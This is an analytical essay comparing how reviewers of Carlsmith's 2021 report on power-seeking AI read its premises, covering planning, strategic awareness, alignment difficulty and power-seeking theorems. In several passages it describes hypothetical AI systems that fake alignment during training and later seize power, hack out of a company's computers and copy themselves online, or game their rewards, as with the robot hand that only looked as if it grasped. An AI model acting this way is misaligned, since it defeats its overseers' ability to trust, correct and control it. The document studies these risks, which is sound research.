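We have less evidence about the other reviewers. Carlsmith published a short summary of each reviewer's main objections, but it doesn't explain the Incentives figures from Nanda, Levinstein, Tarsney or Wallace. He describes Kokotajlo and Lifland as more confident than he is about incentives, also without giving a reason. Anonymous 1 suggested that demand for machine learning might slow down, which could explain a figure of 50%, though Carlsmith doesn't connect the two. Anonymous 2 had doubts about the definition of an APS system.

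Thorstad's 20% most needs explaining, and the summary offers only a hint of the reason. He wanted Carlsmith to be clearer about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness a system must have. If he was picturing a system that meets very demanding criteria, he could have reached 20% with an ordinary reading of "strong".

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims and notes that one might challenge Incentives on financial or sociopolitical grounds. He wrote that paper after giving his 20% answer in 2021, so it doesn't explain that answer. Dropping the condition that APS systems are feasible does change the question, because anyone who doubts their feasibility then has to lower Incentives as well. But even if Thorstad had answered the unconditional question in 2021, dividing 20% by his 75% for Timelines would give a conditional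 estimate of only about 27%, still the lowest in the group.

### An argument over 90%

In 2025 several people argued about this premise on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under Buck's *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. The post defends people who propose relatively cheap safety measures to AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that moderates had believed things that were badly wrong. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he remembered as including "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

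A second commenter objected that this was false, because strong incentives aren't the same as somebody trying and an APS system is much more specific than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction and explained that he had been posting from his phone. The second commenter still thought the report was wrong in important ways, partly because AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. This commenter put the probability of the premise itself at about 90%, but warned that the figure might depend a lot on what "strong incentives" means.

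A third commenter thought even 90% was far too low and offered to bet against it. Their proposed test, which Carlsmith would probably have accepted in 2021, was whether more than $1 billion a year was being spent towards building APS systems. They had trouble imagining any definition of "strong incentives" that the world didn't already meet, since people were "clearly trying to do this right now".

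The second commenter then explained that "strong" was supposed to mean much more than $1 billion, and that the 90% applied specifically to APS systems when people could first build them. The remaining 10% covered the chance that some other kind of AI would turn out surprisingly better by then. Such an AI might fall just outside the definition, for example because it didn't need an accurate model of what it could do with more power.

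The second commenter also wanted to exclude a future in which other systems automate the whole economy and strong incentives to build APS systems appear only long afterwards. The commenter even considered the possibility of "radical superbabies" arriving first. After more thought, the commenter raised the figure to perhaps 95%, though 90% still didn't seem crazy.

By this point, much of the disagreement had gone. The second commenter was very confident that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system, so the third commenter's test wasn't in dispute. The remaining question was which technology will be ahead at a particular moment, and the third commenter never gave a separate probability for that. So the exchange is good evidence that different readings caused much of this gap, but we can't calculate how much. The gap was also small, since moving from 90% to 100%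 multiplies an overall estimate by only 1.11.

### What has happened since

As of 2026, the two easier readings are satisfied. The leading AI companies openly say they want to build agents that can do advanced work on their own, and they spend far more than $1 billion a year on AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the companies are "trying really hard" to make their systems good at AI research and development. Scientific research is one of the powerful tasks in Carlsmith's definition.

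Companies don't need to want strategic awareness for its own sake. Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that training systems on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what they understand about their situation. If such training is the most efficient way to make a capable agent, the agent will be strategically aware too.

The comparative reading is harder to settle. Many companies are betting on agents, which is some evidence that agents will beat the alternatives, but companies can bet wrongly, and much useful AI doesn't need to plan. When a reader of the draft asked which premises Carlsmith had changed his mind about most, he replied that he had become more aware of how many uses of AI might be covered by systems that don't plan, lack strategic awareness, or have other limits. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, he found it plausible that people could get many of the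 benefits of superintelligent AI without strategically aware systems that plan far ahead.

The timing reading depends on when APS systems first become feasible. If some of the agents on sale in 2026 already qualify, we can compare them with their rivals now. If none do, better alternatives could still arrive first, as the second commenter feared. A reviewer's 50% estimate is therefore very hard to defend today as an answer about spending, but it could still be reasonable as an answer about which kind of system will win.

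### What a shared reading would change

If every reviewer had used an easy reading and answered 90%, with their other figures unchanged, Thorstad's product would be 4.5 times larger but still only about 0.0001%. Nanda's would rise from 9% to about 16%, Levinstein's from 11% to 16%, and Anonymous 1's from about 2% to 4%. These increases are probably overestimates, because someone who adopts an easier reading should usually lower some of the later figures, as Ruth did. In Nanda's case, an increase of seven percentage points might be enough to affect a decision.

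## Did reviewers have the same kind of AI system in mind?

All six premises depend on what counts as an APS system, whereas the word "strong" appears in only one. A reviewer who interprets "APS system" unusually is therefore answering every question about a different kind of system than the other reviewers.

Suppose Mei thinks there is a 20% chance that people will be able to build a single model that qualifies by 2070, and a further 30% chance that they will be able to do it only with a network of many smaller models. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% in the first case and 2% in the second. If only single models count, her Timelines figure is 20% and her total is 2%. If networks count as well, her Timelines figure is 50% and her total is 2.6%. Counting networks multiplies her Timelines figure by 2.5 but roughly halves the product of her other five answers, so her total rises by only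 30%.

### Two versions of AlphaGo

The best-documented misunderstanding is about planning. An AI system's policy is the rule that determines what it does next based on what it has observed. Garfinkel wrote on his form that a system can improve its policy by trying things in the real world or by using a simulation to predict what would happen. He called it planning when the simulation is somehow internal to the system. AlphaGo plans when it plays out possible sequences of moves before choosing one, but a robot hand that practises on a simulated Rubik's cube is only learning, because the simulation seems external to it.

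Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel had different concepts. He cared about whether a system decides what to do by modelling the effects of its actions, even if its policy stays exactly the same. They disagreed, for example, about feedforward networks, in which information passes from input to output without loops. Carlsmith thought such a network could do the kind of thinking people do when they plan a trip or design part of a particle collider. Garfinkel couldn't see how it could plan at all, however large.

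In the comments under the published reviews, Garfinkel compared two versions of AlphaGo. One uses tree search, choosing a move by simulating the results of different options. The other immediately plays whatever its trained network suggests. Garfinkel thought the version without search wouldn't be planning, however well it played. Another hour to consider a move wouldn't improve its choice.

This exchange led Carlsmith to separate Joe-planning, in which a simulation helps determine the output, from Ben-planning, in which the simulation also improves the policy. To tell them apart, he suggested giving a system a problem, letting it simulate and answer, and then giving it the same problem again. A Ben-planner could do better the second time because it had learned from its first simulation. Carlsmith noted that people usually do both.

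These names don't quite fit Garfinkel's own example. A finished copy of AlphaGo with search starts every game with the same network, so having searched a position yesterday doesn't help it today. It finds better moves only by searching for longer. That ability is a third property, which Carlsmith also discussed, though he thought it had little to do with the difference between Joe-planning and Ben-planning.

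| Property | AlphaGo without search | AlphaGo with search | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something like a simulation helps determine the output (Joe-planning) | Perhaps, with enough layers | Yes | Yes |
| The output improves with more time to think | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulating improves later attempts at the same problem (Ben-planning, on Carlsmith's test) | No | No | Yes |

Garfinkel was unsure whether powerful planning would emerge in networks with simple loops, and thought the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 generally do better on hard problems when they have longer. They also have a kind of loop, because they write out intermediate steps and read them back as they continue. By the standard of his AlphaGo example, it is now hard to argue that the leading systems can't plan.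 But a model with fixed weights starts afresh on each task unless it keeps notes, so it may not be a Ben-planner.

### What they still disagreed about

Distinguishing the senses of planning mostly resolves the dispute about whether useful work requires it. Garfinkel had argued that a system needn't plan to acquire a useful policy, and Carlsmith that for some jobs the finished policy has to include planning, but both claims can be true. Carlsmith also accepted that his case for usefulness might be weaker for Ben-planning, since a machine could work out how to build a car on a strange planet without being any better at it the next time. This somewhat reassured him, because he found systems that learn by planning scarier, but he worried that people would want systems that keep learning anyway.

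The dispute about power is harder to resolve. Garfinkel pointed out that a system can pick up useful habits without planning, as a chess program can learn to protect its queen just by playing enough games. He thought planning might be dangerous mainly because it hides the practice. An AI that learned to murder by trial and error would alert people through its early failures. Garfinkel imagined a Bond villain who had to learn world domination the way people learn to ride a bike, and who would presumably get caught while still bad at it. An AI that practises inside a simulation nobody can interpret might give no such warning.

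Carlsmith worried more about a Joe-planner discovering that power would help it, which could happen even if its training had never rewarded power-seeking. In his example, a developer's earlier Joe-planners never sought power. The developer then trains a new one that runs more sophisticated simulations, and on some inputs these show that seeking power would help.

Garfinkel was willing to believe that planning adds a lot of risk, but he felt "fairly confused" about how and wanted more analysis than Carlsmith had given. So they still differed over how much danger planning adds and where it comes from. It was also unsettled whether larger networks would plan. Garfinkel came to accept that a feedforward network could conceivably Joe-plan, but only with a huge number of layers, and he wasn't sure that bigger networks would tend to start planning. One commenter expected they would with enough size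 and training. Another thought a network could do it with fewer layers than Garfinkel supposed, partly because developers can reuse the same ones.

Garfinkel suspected that differences over planning are an underappreciated source of disagreement about AI risk, particularly about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers trained it for. That may be true of the wider debate, but his own estimates for the early premises show little sign of it. He and Carlsmith both gave 80% for Incentives. Garfinkel gave 30% for Timelines, less than half of Carlsmith's 65%, but probably not because he had a strict idea of planning, since he expected developers to find planning efficient. His view of planning more likely affected his 15% for Alignment Difficulty, where he discussed planning at length as a possible source of danger.

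### Couch potatoes and corporations

Garfinkel was also nervous about the phrase "in pursuit of objectives". He described a couch potato who plays video games, runs the occasional errand, and considers going to the gym but stays home. This person makes plans and understands how power works, and so seems to meet two of the three conditions for an APS system. But few readers will picture such a person when they read about strategically aware planners. Garfinkel thought that talk of objectives makes harmless behaviour seem like a delicate balance, like keeping an object from flying off with thousands of powerful rockets strapped to it.

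Carlsmith agreed that a couch potato is a strategically aware planner, and he listed confusion about "pursuing objectives" as one of the most likely ways his concepts could mislead. He added that a couch potato will usually do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and so does seek power when it takes little effort. It is harder to build a machine that is equally unthreatening but outperforms people at science, hacking and political strategy. Carlsmith conceded that some excellent scientists are a bit like couch potatoes, which made such a machine easier to imagine.

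The two men agreed that the couch potato plans and is strategically aware, so they weren't disputing what those terms cover. But reviewers can accept the same definition and still picture different typical cases. Someone who pictures a talented homebody will probably expect less trouble than someone who pictures a ruthless strategist, and a more precise definition might not bring their estimates together.

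Whether a group of models counts as one system is a more straightforward matter of definition. Garfinkel observed that groups rather than individuals perform most of the powerful tasks on Carlsmith's list. Developing the International Space Station, for instance, took thousands of people and many pieces of software. If AI took over work like that, the "system" might be a fully automated corporation that plans as a whole, even if none of the models inside it does much planning.

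Carlsmith's definition includes such a corporation, but Garfinkel suggested focusing on unified systems and perhaps excluding loose networks of thousands of models. He thought the danger in a network might come from how developers connect the models, in which case human institutions would be a better comparison than human evolution, and keeping people involved at key points would be more promising. He was tentatively more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking arises only from the interaction of many models, and Carlsmith agreed.

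But Carlsmith cautioned against concluding that modular AI would have none of the problems he described. If developers have to train models for the basic abilities because they can't write them by hand, much of the useful thinking probably happens inside the individual models, where the usual difficulties arise. He did grant that thinking of a system as an agent could mislead. Google, for example, is an agent in some sense, but anyone who predicts its behaviour as if it were a very large human will often be wrong.

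A reviewer who shares this optimism and includes corporations should therefore, like Mei, give a higher figure for Timelines and lower ones for later premises. Garfinkel didn't say which definition his 30% assumed.

### How much strategic awareness?

Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires only "reasonable accuracy" about the effects of gaining and keeping power, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A program might have just enough strategic awareness to know that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off, or enough to plan a ten-year campaign to win control of several armies.

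Aschenbrenner thought much of the argument, perhaps most, depended on strategic awareness, and he found the line between strategic awareness and agentic planning "a bit fuzzy". Carlsmith answered that planning means using a model of the world to pursue objectives, while strategic awareness is about how sophisticated that model is.

Aschenbrenner had a very sophisticated AI in mind. He argued that to deceive people over the long run, an AI would have to appear harmless throughout extensive testing and then extensive real-world use. It would also have to coordinate with similar AIs doing the same, until they had enough power to reveal their true intentions. He expected this long-range planning to be much harder to build than a human-level language model. Carlsmith agreed that the planning would probably have to be quite sophisticated, but he wasn't thinking only of deception and didn't think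 the AIs had to coordinate.

Aschenbrenner then gave 25% for Timelines, explaining that "APS systems like this" were substantially less likely than very powerful AI in general. Carlsmith's definition doesn't mention years of coordinated deception, so Aschenbrenner may have required more of an APS system than Carlsmith did. Alternatively, he may have used the same requirements and thought them harder to meet. To tell which, we would need his probability for an AI that understands power reasonably well but couldn't keep up a deception for years.

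Aschenbrenner's later answers offer a partial check on whether he used a stricter definition of APS systems than Carlsmith did. Anyone who counts only master deceivers as APS systems should find them more dangerous than Carlsmith's broader class, and should raise some of the later figures. Aschenbrenner kept Carlsmith's figures for Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures and halved the one for Disempowerment, reasoning that if APS systems arrive late, people will have more experience and better tools for handling them. So if he did use a stricter definition, it lowered his first answer without visibly raising the others.

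Other reviewers who wanted clearer definitions didn't give low figures for Timelines. Lifland asked what strategic awareness was and gave 65%, the same as Carlsmith. Thorstad asked how much of it a system must have and gave 75%. That counts somewhat against the idea that he had an extraordinarily demanding kind of system in mind when he gave 20% for Incentives, because he should also have thought such a system harder to build. Anonymous 2's figure could mean more than 99% or more than 0.99%. Better evidence came later from a forecaster who gave two answers for two definitions of strategic awareness.

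### Thresholds and forecasts

Leaving out Anonymous 2, the reviewers' estimates for Timelines range from Wallace's 10% to Anonymous 1's 90%. The third column below multiplies each reviewer's probabilities for the later premises, which gives the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible. The last column lists the objections about timing or definitions from Carlsmith's summary of the reviews.

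| Reviewer | Timelines | Later premises multiplied | Objection about timing or definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2.5% | – |
| Soares | 85% | 90% | Expects shorter timelines |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 57% | Median date of 2030 |
| Levinstein | 75% | 15% | – |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00003% | Wants planning and strategic awareness clarified |
| Lifland | 65% | 46% | Wants strategic awareness clarified |
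| Nanda | 65% | 14% | Wanted more discussion of timelines |
| Tarsney | 55% | 6% | – |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 1.4% | Expects longer timelines; wants the roles of planning and modularity clarified |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 2.1% | Expects longer timelines |
| Wallace | 10% | 17%, without Catastrophe | Expects longer timelines |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *8%* | |

If reviewers differed mainly in how formidable a system they required, those with low figures for Timelines should tend to have high figures in the third column, because more formidable systems are harder to build and more dangerous once built. Instead, among the eight reviewers who gave a clear figure for every premise, not counting Thorstad, the two figures tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their logarithms. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner are low in both columns, and Kokotajlo and Lifland are fairly high in both.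 This is only weak evidence that thresholds weren't the main cause, because general optimism could hide their effect and the correlation disappears if Thorstad is included.

Kokotajlo's answer looks most like a forecast of progress, because he attached a date to it. His median of 2030 means a 50% chance by then, but he gave only 77% by 2070. Either he thought any delay past 2030 would probably be long, or the two figures refer to different milestones.

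The threshold explanation fits Wallace and Anonymous 1 better, though not completely. They could have given opposite answers on Timelines and High-Impact Failures because Wallace had a very capable system in mind and Anonymous 1 a much less capable one. But Anonymous 1 also gave 90% for Disempowerment, which is surprisingly high for a less capable system.

Wallace also suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to make an APS system at all. If so, developers can't build such systems until they have solved part of the alignment problem, which could explain both his 10% for Timelines and his 30% for Alignment Difficulty. Anonymous 1 raised a similar possibility, that progress might require better control over how AI makes decisions, but gave much higher estimates for those premises, 90% and 80%.

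Reviewers may also have used different standards for "advanced capability". In his replies to Garfinkel, Carlsmith said he meant capability by the standards of 2021. An AI that can out-hack any human would therefore qualify in 2060, even if everyone's defences had improved so much that its skill gained it little power. Garfinkel's simpler definition would exclude that AI because it requires the ability to predict how to get lasting power over users. A reviewer who judged capability by the standards of 2060 would give a lower figure for Timelines and should give higher figures for the later premises.

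Carlsmith's summary includes no reason for Levinstein's, Tarsney's or Anonymous 1's Timelines figure, so we can't tell whether they had a different standard for what counts as the AI system or a different forecast of when it would arrive. We can still work out how much this could matter. Replacing Garfinkel's 30% with Carlsmith's 65% would raise his total only from 0.4% to 0.9%. The same replacement would raise Wallace's total from about 2% to 11%, before any reduction for Catastrophe, which is higher than Carlsmith's 2021 estimate. But if Wallace had been picturing a more formidable system than Carlsmith, his figures for the later premises should also come down, and his total would rise by less.

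## Did "superficially attractive to deploy" hide a disagreement about alignment?

Estimates for Alignment Difficulty range from Thorstad's 0.1% to Anonymous 1's 80%, a factor of 800. Garfinkel, who gave 15%, wrote that this premise seemed to be his most important disagreement with Carlsmith.

The premise is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that never engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input they receive than to build ones that sometimes do but look good enough that somebody might want to deploy them. So a reviewer can think that safe systems will be extremely hard to build and still give a low estimate, if they expect it to be about as hard to make an unsafe system look attractive.

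### Three loose terms

Three terms in the premise have no definite threshold, and they don't all push the answer in the same direction.

| Term | Strict reading | Generous reading | Which gives the higher answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "much harder" | Safe systems take many more years or cost several times as much | Safe systems take a few extra months of work | Generous |
| "practically PS-aligned" | The system never seeks any unintended power, however little | The system may do so in small, harmless ways | Strict |
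| "at least superficially attractive to deploy" | A careful developer would want to deploy it after thorough testing | At least one developer would be tempted, perhaps despite knowing about the flaw | Generous |

Carlsmith pointed out that it's generally easier to make a technology that works than one that is also safe. Building a plane that can fly at all is easier than building one that flies reliably in many conditions. If any extra difficulty counted, the premise would be almost certain, so its probability depends heavily on what "much harder" means. Soares thought people could fail at alignment even if it isn't all that hard. Someone with his view could reject the premise and still expect a disaster.

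With "practically PS-aligned", a higher standard of safety gives a higher answer, because fewer systems meet it. The answer also depends on how people use the system. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Carlsmith pays Bob for his work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account, so Bob's selfishness needn't cause any trouble. Similarly, an AI that would steal only if it had access to the account is practically PS-aligned if it never gets access. Two reviewers could agree about an AI's goals and still give different answers because one expects developers to keep it away from the bank account. Carlsmith warned that such precautions have to keep up with the AI's abilities, since if Bob were better at hacking, he might get in anyway.

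"Superficially attractive" covers systems that decision-makers know are misaligned as well as systems whose misalignment they haven't noticed. Carlsmith imagined superintelligent chimpanzees that do extremely useful work for the right rewards but want food and entertainment for themselves. He thought some people would use them despite recognising that they would sometimes grab power. Garfinkel said the part of the report that most changed his views was its explanation of why people might knowingly use misaligned systems. A reviewer who took "attractive" to mean "apparently safe" would leave out cases like the chimpanzees and give a lower estimate.

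Nanda, at 70%, thought the report's discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and not enough on people's biases. If developers are prone to wishful thinking, more unsafe systems will look attractive to them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems whose work seems good and useful more often than it is, especially on tasks that are hard to check. It also describes these systems as getting better at seeming useful faster than they get better at being useful. That makes it easier to build a superficially attractive system, but producing poor work that looks good isn't power-seeking.

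Lifland objected that the premises leave out systems that people deploy even though they aren't superficially attractive. How many cases this omits depends on what "superficially attractive" means. If a system has to pass a careful developer's tests to count as attractive, the premise excludes every case in which a reckless company releases a system that failed them. If it only has to tempt somebody to deploy it, the premise covers most of those cases, and the main exception is a system that gets out by accident. The omitted cases would raise Lifland's estimate of the overall danger, but they are no reason to change his 75% for this premise.

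### How bad does it have to be?

Garfinkel noted beside his 15% estimate that he was "a little unsure what counts as PS-misaligned". Some cases seemed relatively mild or benign to him, so he assumed some minimum level of seriousness. This shows that at least one reviewer had to choose his own interpretation, and the one he chose lowers the estimate.

It need not lower the overall estimate, though. Suppose Leila thinks there is a 60% chance that preventing all misaligned power-seeking will be much harder, but only a 15% chance that preventing the serious kind will be. She also thinks only the serious kind can end in catastrophe, and that it would do so 30% of the time. If she counts only serious cases, her total is 15% × 30%, or 4.5%. If she counts mild ones as well, she should answer 60% here and lower the product of her later answers from 30% to 7.5%, a boundary shift that leaves her total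 at 4.5%.

Garfinkel's later answers don't fit this pattern. If he had excluded mild cases that Carlsmith included, his probabilities for the next three premises should have been higher than Carlsmith's, but all three are lower. Multiplying the probabilities for the last four premises gives 1.7% for Garfinkel and 9.9% for Carlsmith. If the two had differed only in how serious a case had to be to count, those products would be equal, so that difference explains little or none of the sixfold gap.

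Different interpretations of "superficially attractive to deploy" might explain more of the gap between Garfinkel and Anonymous 1. Garfinkel gave 15% for Alignment Difficulty and 50% for High-Impact Failures, while Anonymous 1 gave 80% and 10%. The products of the two premises are nearly equal, at 7.5% for Garfinkel and 8% for Anonymous 1. Perhaps Anonymous 1 counted many mild alignment failures that people would catch early, and Garfinkel had already left them out. The match could also be a coincidence, since Carlsmith's summary doesn't include how Anonymous 1 understood the term.

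The opposite happened with Aschenbrenner, whose estimate matches Carlsmith's but seems to describe something else. He accepted the 40% but added that the "vast majority" of it was for systems that are only subtly misaligned, not ones carrying out a "crazy 20 year deception scheme". His example was an AI that tries to maximise GDP. It understands what GDP is and doesn't fiddle the statistics, but it may neglect opera because GDP doesn't fully capture the value of culture.

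Aschenbrenner didn't say how much of the 40% was left for severe misalignment. If "vast majority" meant 90%, the remainder would be 4%. He would then be more optimistic than Garfinkel about severe misalignment, even though his written answer is more than twice as high. The two may have set different thresholds for severity, so the comparison is rough.

In the GDP example, an AI that neglects opera has a flawed goal, but it isn't seeking power unless it also does something like resist correction. If Aschenbrenner counted every subtly misaligned system, he was answering a broader question than the one on the form. He did, however, expect some of these systems to do damage on the scale of climate change.

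Carlsmith replied that he didn't see subtle misalignment and 20-year schemes as the main categories. He had in mind, for instance, an AI that hacks its way out of a company's computers, copies itself onto the internet and starts quietly making money. This isn't subtle, but it doesn't require decades of deception either. A reviewer who thinks only of the two extremes might forget to give this middle category any probability.

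Aschenbrenner also gave substantive reasons for optimism. He expected developers to solve basic alignment problems, such as getting an AI to do roughly what they want in the near future, because nobody can use an AI that fails at this. He also thought superintelligent systems that only answer questions might help people align more dangerous ones. Carlsmith agreed they would help a lot, if people could build ones that answered honestly and didn't develop long-term goals of their own. Aschenbrenner's estimate doesn't reflect this optimism because he copied Carlsmith's number.

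### From a flawed goal to a search for power

Some reviewers gave low answers mainly because they doubted that an AI with flawed objectives would seek power. Carlsmith concluded that if an APS system misbehaves on some input because of a problem with its objectives, it will very probably also seek power in unintended ways on some input, because power helps with flawed objectives as much as with good ones.

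*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares power to fuel, which almost all drivers need to stop for, wherever they are going. An AI could therefore be dangerous without wanting to hurt people, because it might take what it needs and be indifferent to the consequences.

The other half of Carlsmith's case is that it may be hard to give a system the right objectives. One of the two problems he described is that developers often reward something that usually goes along with what they want, but stops doing so when a system pursues it hard enough. In one experiment, human judges rewarded a robot hand when it appeared to grasp an object, and it learned to look as if it was grasping the object instead of actually grasping it.

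The second problem would remain even if developers rewarded exactly the right thing, because a system selected for doing something well may not have doing it as a goal. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most men who could pass on more of them by donating sperm don't.

Carlsmith thought developers could also keep a system's goals short-term, limit its abilities, or control its options, as he did with Bob. But he saw three reasons why making APS systems safe might be unusually difficult. People may not understand how the systems think, the systems may try to pass safety tests, and a mistake could do enormous harm.

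### Fire exits and toy cars

Garfinkel found this the least convincing part of the report. He accepted that for the vast majority of possible goals, the best strategy would involve taking harmful amounts of power, but not that an AI with some flaw in its goals would therefore be likely to seek power.

In Garfinkel's main counterexample, developers use human feedback to train a planning AI. They don't want it to hurt anybody or use doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalise anything even close to violence, so the AI learns to rate violent plans very poorly. But the training environment has only one fire exit, and the AI learns to avoid only that door. When the developers move it to a new building, it stays peaceful but occasionally walks through a fire exit. Its objectives are flawed, but it isn't seeking power. Garfinkel couldn't see why such cases should be rare.

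Carlsmith called this a useful type of example. The AI's mistake is giving too little weight to a rule about doors, and he agreed that it was much less clear why such a flaw would give it a reason to seek power. He suggested that the danger may depend on whether an AI mostly cares about producing outcomes or about following rules. His report covered both kinds of objective, and he said the topic deserved more clarity.

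Garfinkel's other example is a toy car that can't plan. It can first turn its engine on or leave it off, and if the engine is on, it can choose among many speeds. Nearly every possible journey requires the engine, so turning it on is the right move for almost any goal the car might have. Yet it would be easy to train the car to leave the engine off by penalising it whenever the engine starts. Dividing the speeds into much finer steps would add vastly more journeys that need the engine, but it wouldn't make the training any harder. So we can't use the number of goals that favour an action to judge how hard it is to train a system not to take it.

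The car has only one bad option, while a real AI would have a huge variety. Garfinkel considered this complication, giving the example of an AI that has learned to avoid doors with "EXIT" in green paint but might walk through one with "EXIT" in red. But he thought it would take an extraordinarily large failure of this kind for an AI consistently penalised for violence to conquer the world. He also did not expect people to reward increasingly terrible behaviour for long enough to accidentally train an AI to be good at conquest.

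Carlsmith replied that he was more worried about rewarding good behaviour that an AI produces for bad reasons. Suppose training gives a science AI the goal of learning as much science as possible. The AI works out that hurting people to learn more would get it caught now, but might work later when nobody can stop it. It then behaves perfectly for the rest of its training, and the developers reward it. On this account, there may be no failed attempts to harm people that would alert them. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann (2022) similarly argue that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that conflict with human interests, and could strategically act as if they were aligned.

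Carlsmith admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", but said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. The AI has to acquire a goal that rewards power, its incentives have to work out as described, and the developers have to miss the deception. A reviewer who thinks any of those steps is unlikely has a substantive reason for a low answer, however they interpret "superficially attractive".

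Carlsmith and Garfinkel also disagreed about what human history implies. Carlsmith noted in his report that human behaviour fits the idea that power is useful for many goals. Garfinkel answered that violence often helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be strange if people never sought power. AI developers, he argued, would almost never reward murder and could regularly reward a system for letting someone switch it off. He found it reassuring that most people find many violent acts almost unthinkable despite their violent ancestry, and he could easily imagine an AI reacting the same way.

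Carlsmith agreed that this might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that an AI trained never to kill anyone might find a loophole, such as freezing people. People also want AI systems to seek some kinds of power, such as useful knowledge, so developers can't simply penalise everything that resembles power-seeking.

### Planes and trousers

Garfinkel also replied to Carlsmith's comparison with planes. He said it would be very easy to make trousers that explode, by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers produces an explosion by accident. He thought it was still open whether a useful AI that is very unlikely to kill everyone is more like a plane that is very unlikely to crash or a pair of trousers that is very unlikely to explode.

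Carlsmith liked the example. He said many people who worry about AI think power-seeking is a natural way for APS systems to fail, because power would help the systems achieve their objectives. If that assumption is false, he wrote, "things are really looking up". The two men understood each other well here, and their remaining disagreement was about how AI systems behave.

Carlsmith later described his report's treatment of instrumental convergence as one of its weakest parts, and cited Garfinkel's review as an example of earlier criticism. He still thought it reasonable to expect that a system that misbehaves on some inputs will seek power on some inputs. But the premise concerns the inputs a system actually encounters, and seeking power on some inputs doesn't imply seeking it on those. Whether it will depends on how well people can control the system's objectives, abilities and circumstances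 all at once, which someone has to judge. Carlsmith said his report had offered more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument.

Carlsmith used money to illustrate how much circumstances matter. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He thinks the argument is much cleaner for an AI that could take over very easily in many different ways. For weaker systems, he doesn't think there is a very clean argument. A reviewer who pictured the stronger kind of AI in 2021 could therefore have given a higher answer than one who pictured the weaker kind.

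The change from "some inputs" to "the inputs it meets" could also have misled reviewers. Anyone who accepted the claim about "some inputs" and didn't notice the change would probably have given too high an estimate. We don't know whether any of the twelve reviewers did this.

### What would an AI do with the chance?

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. The second is that the agent is likely to pursue power. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

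The first claim doesn't establish the second, because agents care about more than one thing. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The second claim doesn't establish the third either. He hopes to be paid every month, and so pursues some power, but like most people he finds ruling the world unappealing.

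Several researchers have tried to put the case for power-seeking on a mathematical footing. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V\*(s) is the total reward from s onwards if the agent makes the best possible choices. E is the average over the different reward schemes the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. On this definition, a powerful state is a good starting point for many different goals.

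Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. In a much simplified version, an agent chooses one of four final states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these states at random, being switched off gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so most such agents would avoid it.

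Thorstad objects that "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that only wants to save the whales would seek power in this sense without necessarily seeking power over people. Thorstad also objects that the theorem assumes nothing about the designers, who will be trying to choose good rewards rather than choosing them at random.

He also suggests replacing the "switched off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. Suppose the simplified version has nine Dreamland states and three others. If rewards are assigned at random, the highest falls in Dreamland three-quarters of the time, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would go off to count sheep. If so, developers have an easy way to make AI harmless. But a clever agent might see that all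 the sheep-counting is much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. Garfinkel makes a similar point with his toy car, which doesn't become any harder to train when it has more speeds.

Thorstad extended his criticism to the informal argument from misalignment to disempowerment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). He grants that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. Even an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned. But the argument requires far worse misalignment, such as an AI that sees little wrong with disempowering people, or one that wants something else so much that it is willing to disempower them to get it.

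Supporters of the argument point to experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goal. One agent was rewarded when it could see few unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. He adds that language models understand a great deal about morality and about what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

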